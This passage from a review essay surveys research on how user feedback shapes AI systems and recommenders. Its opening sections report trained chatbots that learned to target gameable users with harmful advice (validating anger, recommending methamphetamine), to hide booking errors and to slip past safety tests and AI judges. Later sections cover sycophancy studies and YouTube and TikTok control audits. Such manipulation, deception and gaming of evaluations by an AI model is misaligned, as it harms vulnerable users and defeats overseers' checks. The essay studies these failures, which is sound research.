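In these first experiments, every user was gameable, so harmful behaviour could earn a good rating from any of them. This is plausible for bookings, because no user can see the error, but many real people with a drug problem would give a bad rating to an assistant that encouraged a relapse. Williams and colleagues therefore reran the therapy setting with a mix of gameable and non-gameable users. The assistant received notes, as if from its memory of earlier chats, implying that the gameable users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent.

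Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while treating the rest appropriately. The researchers showed this by giving the trained model the same message with different notes about the user. In the message, a man said he had yelled at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife. When the notes described him as independent, the assistant offered to help him find the causes of his anger. When they described him as gullible, it told him that his staff and family were weak and that he should show them who was boss.

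Training can favour targeting gameable users even when they are a small minority. Suppose they rate a harmful reply 9 and an honest one 3, while everyone else rates them 2 and 8. If 2% of users are gameable, giving everyone honest advice gets an average rating of 7.90, and giving everyone harmful advice gets 2.14. Giving harmful advice only to the gameable users and honest advice to the rest gets 8.02. Targeting therefore gets the highest average rating, but it beats honest advice for everyone by only 0.12, which a developer could easily overlook.

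The researchers also asked a model trained with users of whom 10% were gameable to write out its reasoning before it replied. The model almost never reconsidered harmful advice in this reasoning, and usually wrote that the advice was good for the user. In one case, it recommended methamphetamine to a man worried about staying awake at work, and wrote that it had to validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy". This is weak evidence of a deliberate plan, because the instructions strongly pushed the model to state its motives, and written reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply. But the results suggest that asking such a model to think first won't make it safe.

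### Tests that missed the problem

Williams and colleagues gave the trained models two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. One sycophancy test measures how much a model's quiz answers change when the user suggests an answer. The other measures how much its feedback on a poem or an argument changes when the user says, for example, that they like it. Lower scores are better on all three.

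| Model | Quiz answers | Feedback on work | Toxic language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% of users gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety data added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Advice, all users gameable | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original. This makes sense, because the test questions contain no notes about gullible users and so don't trigger the behaviour. The model from the advice setting scored better than the original, although it had learned to nudge people towards harmful choices.

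The harmful behaviour also appeared outside the situations used in training. The model trained in the advice setting lied about bookings when the researchers tried it in the booking setting. The standard tests didn't include situations in which the models misbehaved, so Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting replies to the kind of prompts used in training. Outside testers usually can't do this.

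### Safety data and AI judges

The row for safety data shows what happened when the researchers tried to fix the problem by mixing in examples from two public datasets meant to teach models to be helpful and harmless. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. But the test scores improved a lot, so a developer who relied on them would have concluded that the fix had worked. The safety examples probably taught the model how to behave in ordinary conversations, while gameable users continued to reward harmful behaviour with their ratings.

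The researchers also tried four versions of a GPT-4o-mini judge that checked conversations for harm before training. The first had a general instruction to identify harmful behaviour, and the second had a list of principles. The third scored harm from 1 to 5 and removed any conversation that scored above 2. The fourth also used the general instruction, but the researchers kept the conversations it rejected as examples of what not to do. The judges often reduced harm, but no version was consistently the best.

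In the booking setting, they stopped the assistant from claiming false success, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. One user wanted a film festival pass but worried that subtitles might be tiring. After the booking tool failed, the assistant agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested watching a trailer first, without mentioning the error. The judge let many such conversations through, even though it had been told that users couldn't see errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

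In the therapy and political settings, the judge caught most harmful conversations, but the model still learned to produce them. Among the conversations that passed, slightly more encouraging replies presumably received higher ratings. Training would then make the model more encouraging in general, until many of its replies were harmful enough for the judge to remove. Three of the four versions discarded the conversations they rejected, so the model wasn't penalised for producing them. Cursor's agent had exploited the same weakness with its invalid tool calls. But penalising rejected conversations didn't reliably solve the problem either.

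### Which models exploit their users

Williams and colleagues tested too few models to show whether larger ones are safer. For *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They adapted the therapy, advice and political settings so that half of the users in each were gameable. The model wrote five replies to each prompt, and training reinforced those that a simulated user rated above the others.

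The researchers used another AI to score how far each reply encouraged harmful behaviour or, in the political setting, echoed the user's views. They measured exploitation as the gap between the scores for gameable users and those for other users, so a model that encouraged everyone equally would have a gap of zero. Three of the researchers rated 150 replies by hand, and the AI's ratings matched theirs about as well as their own ratings matched one another.

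Larger models exploited users more in some settings but not in others. The table shows rank correlations with the largest gap during training. A correlation of −1 means that a higher value always goes with less exploitation, and +1 means that it always goes with more. For both safety tests, a higher value means a safer model.

| | Therapy | Advice | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | −0.84 | +0.81 | +0.72 |
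| Score on a sycophancy test | +0.31 | −0.87 | −0.57 |
| Resistance to attempts to bypass its safety training | −0.09 | +0.07 | +0.21 |

Larger models exploited gameable users less in the therapy setting and more in the advice setting. The political result is less certain, because leaving out a single model could reduce the correlation to 0.12.

The therapy and advice settings look similar, since in both a user is tempted to do something harmful and asks a chatbot about it. Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step to find out why the results differed. When they told the model that it was a therapy chatbot, larger models no longer exploited users more than smaller ones did. Adding notes that described gameable users as vulnerable shifted the correlation between model size and exploitation slightly further, though the result varied a lot. They then gave gameable and other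 users messages in the same style, so that gameable users no longer sounded as if they were seeking approval. This brought the correlation close to that in the original therapy setting.

The proposed explanation is that larger models respond more cautiously to an explicit warning, such as a therapist's role or a note about vulnerability. But larger models are also better at detecting that a user wants approval, and training can teach them to exploit this. Each change in the experiment was added to the earlier ones, so the experiment doesn't show what equalising the style alone would have done.

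Models also had more room to earn higher ratings without causing harm in the therapy setting. Harmfulness explained only 5% of the variation in gameable users' ratings there, compared with 29% in the advice setting and 65% in the political one. Simulated therapy users gave higher ratings to replies that asked questions and hedged less, so a model could please them without encouraging the habit. But the 5% figure may be low partly because models in this setting wrote fewer harmful replies to begin with.

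Existing safety tests were poor predictors of which models would learn to exploit users. The sycophancy test worked well in the advice setting, where exploitation depended on sensing what the user wanted to hear, but not in therapy. Discrimination test scores and model size also correlated with exploitation, but the direction of both correlations changed between settings. The models' behaviour before training was no better a predictor. Three Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all started with a gap of zero. Halfway through training, the 4-billion-parameter model began exploiting gameable users, and it ended with a larger gap than models with fewer parameters.

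### Why learning from its own replies can protect a model

Training a model only on its own replies can't reinforce a reply it never produces. In these experiments, each model wrote about 1,500 replies to gameable users. If one reply in 100 is harmful at first, training will have about 15 examples to reinforce. If only one in 10,000 is harmful, there is an 86% chance that none will appear. This protection can weaken during training, because each update changes which replies the model is likely to produce. That may have happened with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

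Eshuijs and colleagues found evidence that the protection comes from safety training rather than size. They ran the therapy setting on two models with 7 billion parameters that had not been trained as chat assistants. Both exploited gameable users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while chat models of the same size showed little or no exploitation.

The training method probably matters too. Williams and colleagues selected the best-rated conversations from a large pool, so a rare harmful reply could enter the training data if a user rated it highly. Comparing five replies to a single prompt gives such a reply fewer chances to be selected. Eshuijs and colleagues also infer that a model would lose the protection if it learned from replies written by other models. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and they caution that much larger models may behave differently.

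### Are simulated users too easy to exploit?

The gameable users in both experiments followed instructions to like harmful replies. For example, the model that rated therapy replies might be told that the user wanted to drink and was looking for an excuse. Training on such ratings will tend to reward encouragement to drink. Because the ratings followed instructions, the experiments can't show how many real people would give them. Williams and colleagues accept this, but argue that their results matter if even a small minority would do so. They point out that people like validation and often rate a reply before its harm becomes clear.

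Another concern is that the notes in the therapy setting make it almost explicit who is vulnerable. The researchers tried replacing them with notes implying that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to exploit the red group even faster, perhaps because a warning that someone is gullible makes a safety-trained model more careful. When the researchers removed the notes and left only subtle differences between the users' messages, the model struggled to distinguish the groups after one message but did so easily after two. When even the opening messages were identical, it could judge only from how the user responded. It gave harmful advice in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of those with others.

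This answers much of the objection, but half of the users in these follow-up tests were gameable. With the invented ratings from earlier, a harmful reply has a higher expected rating than a harmless one only if the user is more than 50% likely to be gameable. If half of all users are gameable, even a slight hint is enough, but if only 2% are, the model needs a sign that is more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among others. An explicit note about gullibility could be that informative, but the tone of one message probably isn't. Neither team tested subtle signs with rare gameable users, the combination a chatbot without a memory would most likely face. A chatbot that keeps notes on its users may have much clearer signs.

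### Evidence from real users

Williams and colleagues did not train on real people's ratings, which would have been expensive and ethically doubtful in these settings. They cite the study by Wen and colleagues, in which human evaluators approved more wrong answers after RLHF, as an estimate of what could happen with users. The estimate is conservative because a model usually knows nothing about its annotator and so can't adapt to that person. The comparison is reasonable for factual errors, but missing a bug under time pressure is very different from giving a good rating to an assistant that encourages a relapse.

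They also observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do dangerous things occurred on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. This suggests a link, but it doesn't show that the feedback caused the behaviour. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update is a clearer case of real ratings contributing to flattery. But users complained about flattery in general, so nobody could tell from their complaints whether the model treated vulnerable people differently.

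Researchers can measure manipulation in experiments with people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes several in which participants in the US, the UK and India discussed public policy, finance or health with a model. The experiments tracked changes in beliefs and in decisions with real stakes. They tested what a model can already do to people, so they don't show what it would learn from people's ratings.

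*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about real ratings. The study used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for replies that could distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over personal decisions. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, though such users were not necessarily gameable.

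In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So at least some real users reward the kind of reply that the simulated users rewarded, although some of them may have sincerely wanted to leave a decision to the assistant. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it sometimes scored the riskier reply higher. They did not train an assistant on these ratings, so the study doesn't show what a model would learn from them.

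Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, telling Claude things like "I should have listened to my own intuition". A thumbs-up given when they first received the draft would not have recorded this regret.

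## How using the system changes the judgement behind the feedback

Claude users who regretted sending its drafts could still tell afterwards that the advice had been bad for them. Feedback can only correct a system if people keep this ability while using the system. In some experiments, using an AI system for a few minutes changed how people judged their own conduct, a set of pictures and the system itself. In others, a system changed what people chose but had almost no effect on their opinions.

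### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and found that they endorsed users' conduct 49% more often than people did. On about 3,000 requests for advice, the models' endorsement rate was 48% higher than that of human advisers. The models also endorsed 47% of statements about harmful acts, such as adding a former supervisor's signature to a document. Finally, the researchers took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

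They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four quarrels from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed their conduct or disapproved of it. In the third, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with a model for eight turns. The table shows how many points higher or lower people scored, on a seven-point scale, after an agreeable reply than after a disapproving one.

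| | Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, "human" or "AI" adviser (801 people) | Own quarrel, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Wish to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

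The live chat is the closest to ordinary use and had the smallest effects, with willingness to make amends falling by about 10%. People also trusted the agreeable model 6–9% more in the experiments that compared models. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

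These figures compare the effects of agreement and disapproval, so they don't show how people would have felt without any advice. Criticism may explain some of the difference by making people more willing to apologise. The researchers considered a neutral reply, but readers often took neutral replies as approval. They asked about intentions straight after one interaction, so the results don't show how long the effect lasts or how many people went on to apologise.

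Distrusting AI did not protect participants from its influence. They trusted a reply less and rated it lower when it was labelled as AI-written rather than human-written, but it changed their view of the quarrel just as much. The tone made no difference to their view either, so a developer who removed only the gushing language would not fix the main problem. Participants who considered the adviser objective were influenced more, and participants often described the agreeable model as "objective" or "fair".

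When a reply that agrees with users makes them more convinced that they were right, they will tend to see it as accurate, which is a problem for training on ratings. The reply has changed the judgement that produces the rating, in addition to any liking annotators may have for agreement. Asking more users, or asking them to rate accuracy instead of enjoyment, would not remove the error.

Users' wish to return to an agreeable model could make the problem worse by changing who gives feedback. Suppose 60% of users come back after each agreeable conversation and 50% after each frank one. After five conversations, about 8% of the users who had agreeable conversations remain, compared with 3% of those who had frank ones. If everyone rates equally often, the first group will supply two and a half times as many ratings. Cheng and colleagues think that training for immediate satisfaction has probably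 already made models more agreeable. Their experiments show why this could happen, but they didn't train a model on these ratings.

### Learning a system's mistakes

People can also adopt a system's errors on questions that have a right answer. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed groups of 12 faces to 50 people, each group for half a second, and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition algorithm trained on these answers classified 65% of new groups as "more sad".

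The algorithm exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. If 53% of the answers were "more sad" and the faces gave no clue to which ones, the best strategy would be to say "more sad" every time. The algorithm did that when the researchers trained it on random answers with the same 3-point bias. When they trained it on correct answers with a 3-point bias, its bias stayed at 3 points.

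Next, 50 new people judged 300 groups of faces with the algorithm as a partner. Each person answered first, saw the algorithm's answer, and could then change their own. Before working with the algorithm, they had said "more sad" 49.9% of the time. The share among their initial answers rose to 50.7% in the first block of trials and 61.4% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the algorithm's response to the same faces, so they had learned its bias rather than copied its answers.

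In other groups of 50, the partners' answers came from people. About 55% of these answers were "more sad", which was less biased than the algorithm's answers, so participants had less bias to learn. The researchers also labelled the algorithm's answers as human and the human answers as AI, to separate the effect of the answers from the effect of believing that they came from an AI.

| Source of the partner's answers | What participants were told | Increase in "more sad" answers |
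|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 points |
| AI | Human | 3.9 points |
| Human | AI | 2.5 points |
| Human | Human | 0.9 points (could be chance) |

The stronger bias and the AI label therefore both contributed. Participants also changed their answers in 33% of disagreements with the AI, compared with 11% of disagreements with a partner they knew to be human.

In another experiment, an accurate algorithm improved people's judgement and a biased one skewed it. The 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were heading right, with 30 trials for each of three algorithms. An algorithm that always gave the correct answer reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. One that overestimated by about 25 points made them overestimate by 2.7 points, up from 0.6 when they worked alone. In follow-up tests with 50 people each, longer practice with a single algorithm had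 larger effects. The biased algorithm led people to overestimate by 5 points, and the accurate one reduced their error by 3.6 points.

In the dot experiment, participants with the accurate algorithm made their own estimate and then saw the true figure. This is a good way to learn, but users of a chat assistant seldom know whether its answer is correct. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two had influenced them equally.

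The researchers found a similar effect with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% showed white men. After 100 people had looked at these pictures, they picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32% before. There was no increase in a comparison group that looked at abstract patterns.

These experiments show how bias can pass from people to an algorithm and on to other people. Glickman and Sharot did not train a second algorithm on the judgements that the first had biased, so they did not complete the loop. They also did not test whether the bias lasted. It might fade, because people who worked alone started with a slight bias and lost it with practice.

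### Claude users before and after acting on advice

Conversations with a deployed assistant can show what happens when people act on its advice. Sharma and colleagues searched Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Anthropic's summary of the research reports severe risk of distorted beliefs in one conversation in 1,300, of moral judgements left to Claude in one in 2,100, and of personal decisions left to Claude in one in 6,000. Moderate or severe risks were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

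Actual harm was harder to detect. About one conversation in 2,100 contained signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and about one in 5,600 contained signs that a user had acted against their own values. These figures may be underestimates, because users who regret following Claude's advice may not come back to say so. They also depend on how another Claude model classified the conversations. Its severity ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels.

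Users gave risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, but less often than average when there were signs that someone had acted on Claude's advice or moral judgement against their own values. This suggests that some people notice the fault once they see the consequences. However, the researchers compared different conversations and did not follow the same users before and after they acted. They also identified many of the harmful cases by expressions of regret, which would itself make low ratings more likely.

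Users who had adopted distorted beliefs were the exception. They still gave more thumbs-up ratings than average, and most expressed continued belief instead of regret. Some had come to think the police or intelligence agencies were watching them, and had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result. When Claude has helped convince a user that it has exposed a plot, the user has no reason to give it a thumbs-down, so the feedback fails to correct the error.

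Claude rarely pushed people into this. They usually asked for a verdict or a script, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and seldom objected to the answer. Between late 2024 and late 2025, risky conversations became more common among those that users rated. The researchers can't say whether new models, different users or a greater willingness to discuss personal problems caused the increase.

### Different viewing, similar opinions

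Systems can also change people's behaviour with little effect on their opinions. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a website that resembled YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in the United States. In three of them, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more from lists of recommendations. Some saw balanced lists, with two videos from each side. Others saw slanted lists, in which three of the four videos took the same side as the one they had just watched. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

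The slanted lists changed what people watched. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. But most comparisons showed no detectable change in people's views on the issue, their trust in the media or their feelings about the other party. The exceptions were in one minimum-wage experiment, where slanted lists made conservatives' views 0.03 more conservative on a scale from 0 to 1 and shifted the views of moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05.

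The researchers could reliably detect changes in policy views of 0.02 to 0.04 on this scale, so they would probably have found any larger short-term effects. They did detect persuasion among moderates, where starting with a liberal or a conservative video changed opinions by up to two or three times the smallest effect they could reliably detect. In the fourth experiment, some participants watched videos that became steadily more extreme, and this didn't substantially change their attitudes either. The results don't show what happens after months of viewing, or to a small group of unusually susceptible people.

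In the live chats about quarrels, by comparison, agreement changed people's belief that they were right by about 17% of the scale. The difference isn't surprising, because those participants received a direct verdict on their own conduct, while the YouTube viewers had probably already heard many arguments about gun control. The chat replies also contrasted more sharply, since people got approval from one model or disapproval from the other, whereas the balanced and slanted lists differed by a single video.

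The YouTube experiments also show that feedback can change without a matching change in the judgement behind it. The conservatives' viewing shifted by 12 points when they were offered fewer liberal videos, but their opinions barely changed. A recommender that learned from what people watched could treat that shift as a change in taste, even though the recommendations had caused it.

### Weeks of chatting

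Longer studies have mostly measured well-being or whether people want to keep using AI, not whether they can still judge its replies. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, come closest to measuring how experience changes a preference. In two experiments with a final sample of 944 people, they asked participants whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to a five-minute chat with one or the other. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI chose AI for a future conversation, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

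Five minutes with an AI did little to turn people away from humans. About 68% of the AI group had chosen AI before the chat, and the overall share hardly changed afterwards. In the human group, the share choosing AI fell from 62% to 45.5%. Most of the difference between the groups came from people becoming more willing to talk to a stranger after trying it. They had found the strangers much less judgemental than they expected.

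The ratings also depended on whether the rater had wanted an AI or a person. People who had wanted an AI gave it clearly better ratings than human listeners received, while those who had wanted a person generally did not. Yet when the researchers had a language model score the AI's replies for empathy, the scores were the same for both groups. A developer whose users increasingly prefer AI could therefore see ratings rise even if the replies don't improve.

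Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. Preferences for discussing personal matters shifted towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. This is better evidence of a lasting shift than a choice made straight after one chat. But everyone used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show how preferences would have changed without it.

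Evidence on well-being is mixed. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed chatbot users over time, and 439 of them completed the later survey. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. The study didn't assign people to use a companion, so those already losing touch with friends may have turned to one for that reason. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a semester-long randomised trial of Flourish, an app designed to support well-being. Loneliness fell in both groups but faster among people with the app, who also gained in positive emotions. Regular use of an AI system evidently doesn't have to harm people, but feeling better doesn't show that someone can judge the system's advice.

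### A steered preference or a change of mind?

People often change their minds for good reasons, and an assistant that points out a mistake should change its user's view. A randomised experiment can show that a system caused a change, but not whether the change was an improvement. In the dot experiment, the accurate and biased algorithms influenced people equally, so the researchers could tell learning from distortion only because they knew how many dots were moving to the right.

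Quarrels have no such answer key. The Reddit verdicts are a substitute, but they reflect the norms of one online community, and the live chats had no outside verdict. Researchers could instead give both parties to a quarrel the same kind of assistant. If each became more convinced that they were right, the advice would depend on who was asking rather than on the facts. An assistant that gave both parties the same account might still change their minds, but its influence would not depend on which of them was asking.

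Preferences are harder still to assess, because people can't be wrong about wanting to talk to an AI in the way they can be wrong about dots. Sharma and colleagues compare people's judgements and actions with their deeper, lasting values. By this standard, changing one's behaviour or choosing to rely on advice isn't a loss of control in itself. But a chat log seldom reveals someone's lasting values, so they mostly measured risk and treated regret as a sign of actual harm.

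The studies differ in how far they can separate the two kinds of change:

| Study | Random assignment | Independent check on the change | When researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Yes | Forum verdicts, for imagined quarrels only | Straight after one interaction |
| Glickman and Sharot | Yes | True answers for faces and dots | During or just after the task |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | None | Straight after viewing |
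| Sharma and colleagues | No | Users' regret, if they expressed it | Within the same conversation |
| Shi and colleagues, 28-day trial | Topics only | None | At the end of the 28 days |

Only the face and dot experiments, which involve simple tasks, can clearly distinguish a distorted judgement from an improved one. For advice and personal preferences, a better test would give people time away from the system, tell them how it had been set up to respond, and then ask whether they still held their new view. People who had changed their minds for good reasons would often keep it, while those who dropped it on learning that the assistant agreed with everybody had probably been relying on the assistant's apparent independence.

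## What happens when users try to correct a system

Even when people's judgement is sound and they notice a fault, their correction still has to reach the system and change what it does. Researchers have tested this most directly on video feeds, where viewers can click "Not interested", and on agents that ask for approval before they act. Chat assistants can accept a correction and then not apply it, although they look easier to correct because users can explain what is wrong.

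### YouTube's buttons

YouTube's help pages list several ways for viewers to influence their recommendations (Fortune, 2022). Mozilla, the non-profit group behind the Firefox browser, tested these controls in an experiment described in *Does This Button Work?*. Between December 2021 and June 2022, 22,722 volunteers contributed data through a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. The extension randomly assigned them to five groups. In four groups, the button sent YouTube a dislike, a "Not interested", a "Don't recommend channel" or a request to remove the video from the watch history. In the control group, it sent nothing.

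Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* counts a recommendation as bad if it is too similar to a video the same person had rejected. Research assistants compared about 40,000 pairs of rejected and recommended videos, and a machine learning model trained on their judgements assessed the rest. "Don't recommend channel" worked best but prevented only 43% of bad recommendations, while "Not interested" prevented 11%.

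In the control group, about 2.3% of all pairs were too similar. That rate applies to each rejected video separately, so if someone had rejected ten videos on unrelated subjects, about a fifth of their later recommendations would resemble at least one of them. The 43% and 11% come from pairs that an early version of the model had picked out as likely matches, so they can be used to compare the buttons but can't be applied directly to the 2.3%.

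A more convenient button encouraged people to give more feedback. Volunteers who had the extra button sent about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 in a sixth group that had only YouTube's own controls. This difference was statistically uncertain because a few people were very active. Among volunteers who gave feedback 50 times or fewer, the rates were 50 and 23 per 1,000 videos, and that difference was significant. The button didn't reduce how much people watched.

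YouTube objected that the report "doesn't take into account how our systems actually work", according to infoDOCKET's *YouTube's 'Dislike' Button Doesn't Do What You Think* (2022). The objection is partly fair for the dislike button, because volunteers pressed a button labelled "Stop Recommending" but YouTube received only a dislike, which can also mean that a video on a favourite subject was badly made. The results for "Don't recommend channel" are harder to excuse because its meaning is clear. Recommendations from the rejected channel fell from about 0.4% to 0.1% of the total but did not stop. Some volunteers may have watched the channel again after rejecting it, though Mozilla doubts that this explains every case.

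### Why another audit found the opposite

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, tested the same controls with sock puppets, automated accounts that imitate users. In August 2022, each account watched 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, criticism of religion, left-wing politics or right-wing politics. Afterwards, the topic filled between 20% and 37% of the top ten recommendations on the homepage. Each account then tried 40 times to get rid of the topic, using one method throughout.

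| Control | Bad recommendations prevented, volunteers | Average fall in the topic's share of the homepage, sock puppets |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike | 12% | 45% for videos already watched, 30% for recommended ones |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |
| Remove from history | 29% | 77% |
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |

"Not interested" was the least effective control for the volunteers but the most effective for the sock puppets. Persistence probably explains part of the difference. If each click removed only 5% of what was left of a topic, 40 clicks would remove 87% of it, and few volunteers would have rejected the same topic that many times. The sock puppets also stopped watching the topic once they began rejecting it, while a volunteer could reject one war video and watch another the next day. Volunteers in every group, including the control group, could still use YouTube's own buttons,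 which would shrink the differences between groups.

The two studies also measured different things. Clicking "Don't recommend channel" reduces recommendations from that channel, which are often the videos most similar to the rejected one, but other channels cover the same topic. After the sock puppets used this control, at most 2% of their homepage recommendations came from rejected channels, while 16–24% came from other channels on the topic.

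Both studies found that feedback had less influence on the recommendations beside a video that someone is watching. For the sock puppets, no control had a statistically significant effect there. Mozilla suggests that YouTube may give less weight to past feedback in this case because YouTube has data on what the person is watching at that moment.

The 88% shows what a very determined user could achieve on the homepage, but it is a rough figure because only five accounts tried each control on each topic. The volunteers' results are closer to what ordinary viewers get. Many viewers don't know which controls exist. In a survey of American adults, Liu and colleagues found that 44% had not heard of "Not interested" and 65% had not heard of "Don't recommend channel". Almost everyone knew about the dislike button, but among those who did and had received unwanted recommendations, only 38% had used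 it to remove them.

### Skipping and rejecting videos on TikTok

TikTok relies heavily on implicit feedback, such as whether someone watches a video to the end. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether users can undo the interests the app has inferred. The researchers copied accounts by recording the data that the app sent to TikTok and replaying it from new accounts. This let them run accounts with identical histories at the same time, vary how each one behaved, and compare the effects on the feed.

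The accounts first showed an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting by watching 25 search results and then every video on the chosen topic among 200 in the feed. The chosen topic made up 89 of the 200 videos for cooking and for betting, and 76 for fitness. A comparison account that skipped everything got 17 cooking videos and three each on fitness and betting.

In a preliminary test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos shown to accounts that kept watching them. The share was 16% for accounts that skipped every video within two seconds. It was 4.75% for accounts that marked cooking videos "Not interested", about the same as for accounts that had never shown an interest in cooking. The accounts that used the button had watched each cooking video before rejecting it, so the click affected later recommendations more than the watching did.

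The researchers then ran the full experiment five times per topic. "Not interested" reduced videos on the topic significantly more than skipping in 10 of the 15 runs, and about as much in the other five. In a final phase of 200 more videos, some accounts stopped rejecting the topic and watched it again, while their twins continued to skip or reject it. The researchers counted a relapse if an account that watched the topic again received significantly more videos on it than its twin.

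| Topic | Runs where "Not interested" beat skipping | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Betting came back least often. This can't be only because betting is rare on TikTok, since fitness was just as rare in the comparison account's feed and came back more often.

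The button therefore works, at least for an account that uses it on every video about a topic. But users can reach it only through the "Share" menu or by pressing and holding a video. Real users also do things that the accounts didn't, such as following creators or moving on to a new interest that replaces the old one. Kaplan and colleagues stress that their results don't contradict users who say the button did nothing for them.

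### Is a relapse a failure?

When an account watches every cooking video to the end, TikTok has good evidence that its user wants cooking videos. A feed that didn't adjust would keep applying choices that users had since reversed. On this view, the 11 relapses after skipping are what a responsive system should produce, because skipping was only weak evidence of dislike and the new behaviour contradicted it.

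The five relapses after "Not interested" are harder to defend. Someone trying to stop gambling may reject betting videos because they expect to watch them if they appear. Their click expresses a considered preference and the later watching is a lapse, so the feed should give the click more weight. For someone who was just tired of recipes last month, the later watching is the better guide. TikTok sees the same clicks and watch time from both people, but it could ask them which they meant, or keep a rejection in force until the user withdraws it.

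The experiment doesn't show whether TikTok had discarded the old interest or only suppressed it. To find out, researchers could compare a relapsing account with a new account that starts watching the topic at the same time. If the topic took over the relapsing account's feed faster, TikTok must have retained something from before the rejections. This audit's data can't be used for that test because its comparison accounts never started watching a topic.

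### How long do audit results hold?

Audits of TikTok have replicated poorly. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) spent about nine months of working time repeating audits that other researchers had done about three years earlier. The platform had changed so much that they had to rewrite the software. One of the original audits had found that following an account influenced the feed most, but in the repeat, watching videos had the most influence. The results also depended on which measure the researchers used and on small differences in how the accounts behaved. Following an account didn't seem to work at all on TikTok's website, even for real users, so an auditor could easily conclude that follows don't affect the algorithm when the button is actually broken.

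Results can also differ between topics. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, ran 68 accounts and found that the feed adapted much more to an interest in cooking than to an interest in vaccines, climate change or the flat-earth theory. US politics was an exception among the divisive topics. The feed increasingly showed left-leaning videos, whereas earlier audits had found a push towards right-leaning content. The figures from the cloned accounts cover three topics on one version of the app, so they may not hold for other topics or versions.

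Official audits could in principle repeat such tests regularly. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to undergo independent audits, which cover users' options for changing their recommendations. But *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), an analysis of the audit reports, found that the auditors of Facebook and Instagram had checked only that the option existed and was easy to reach, so an option that had no effect could pass.

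### Telling a feed what to change

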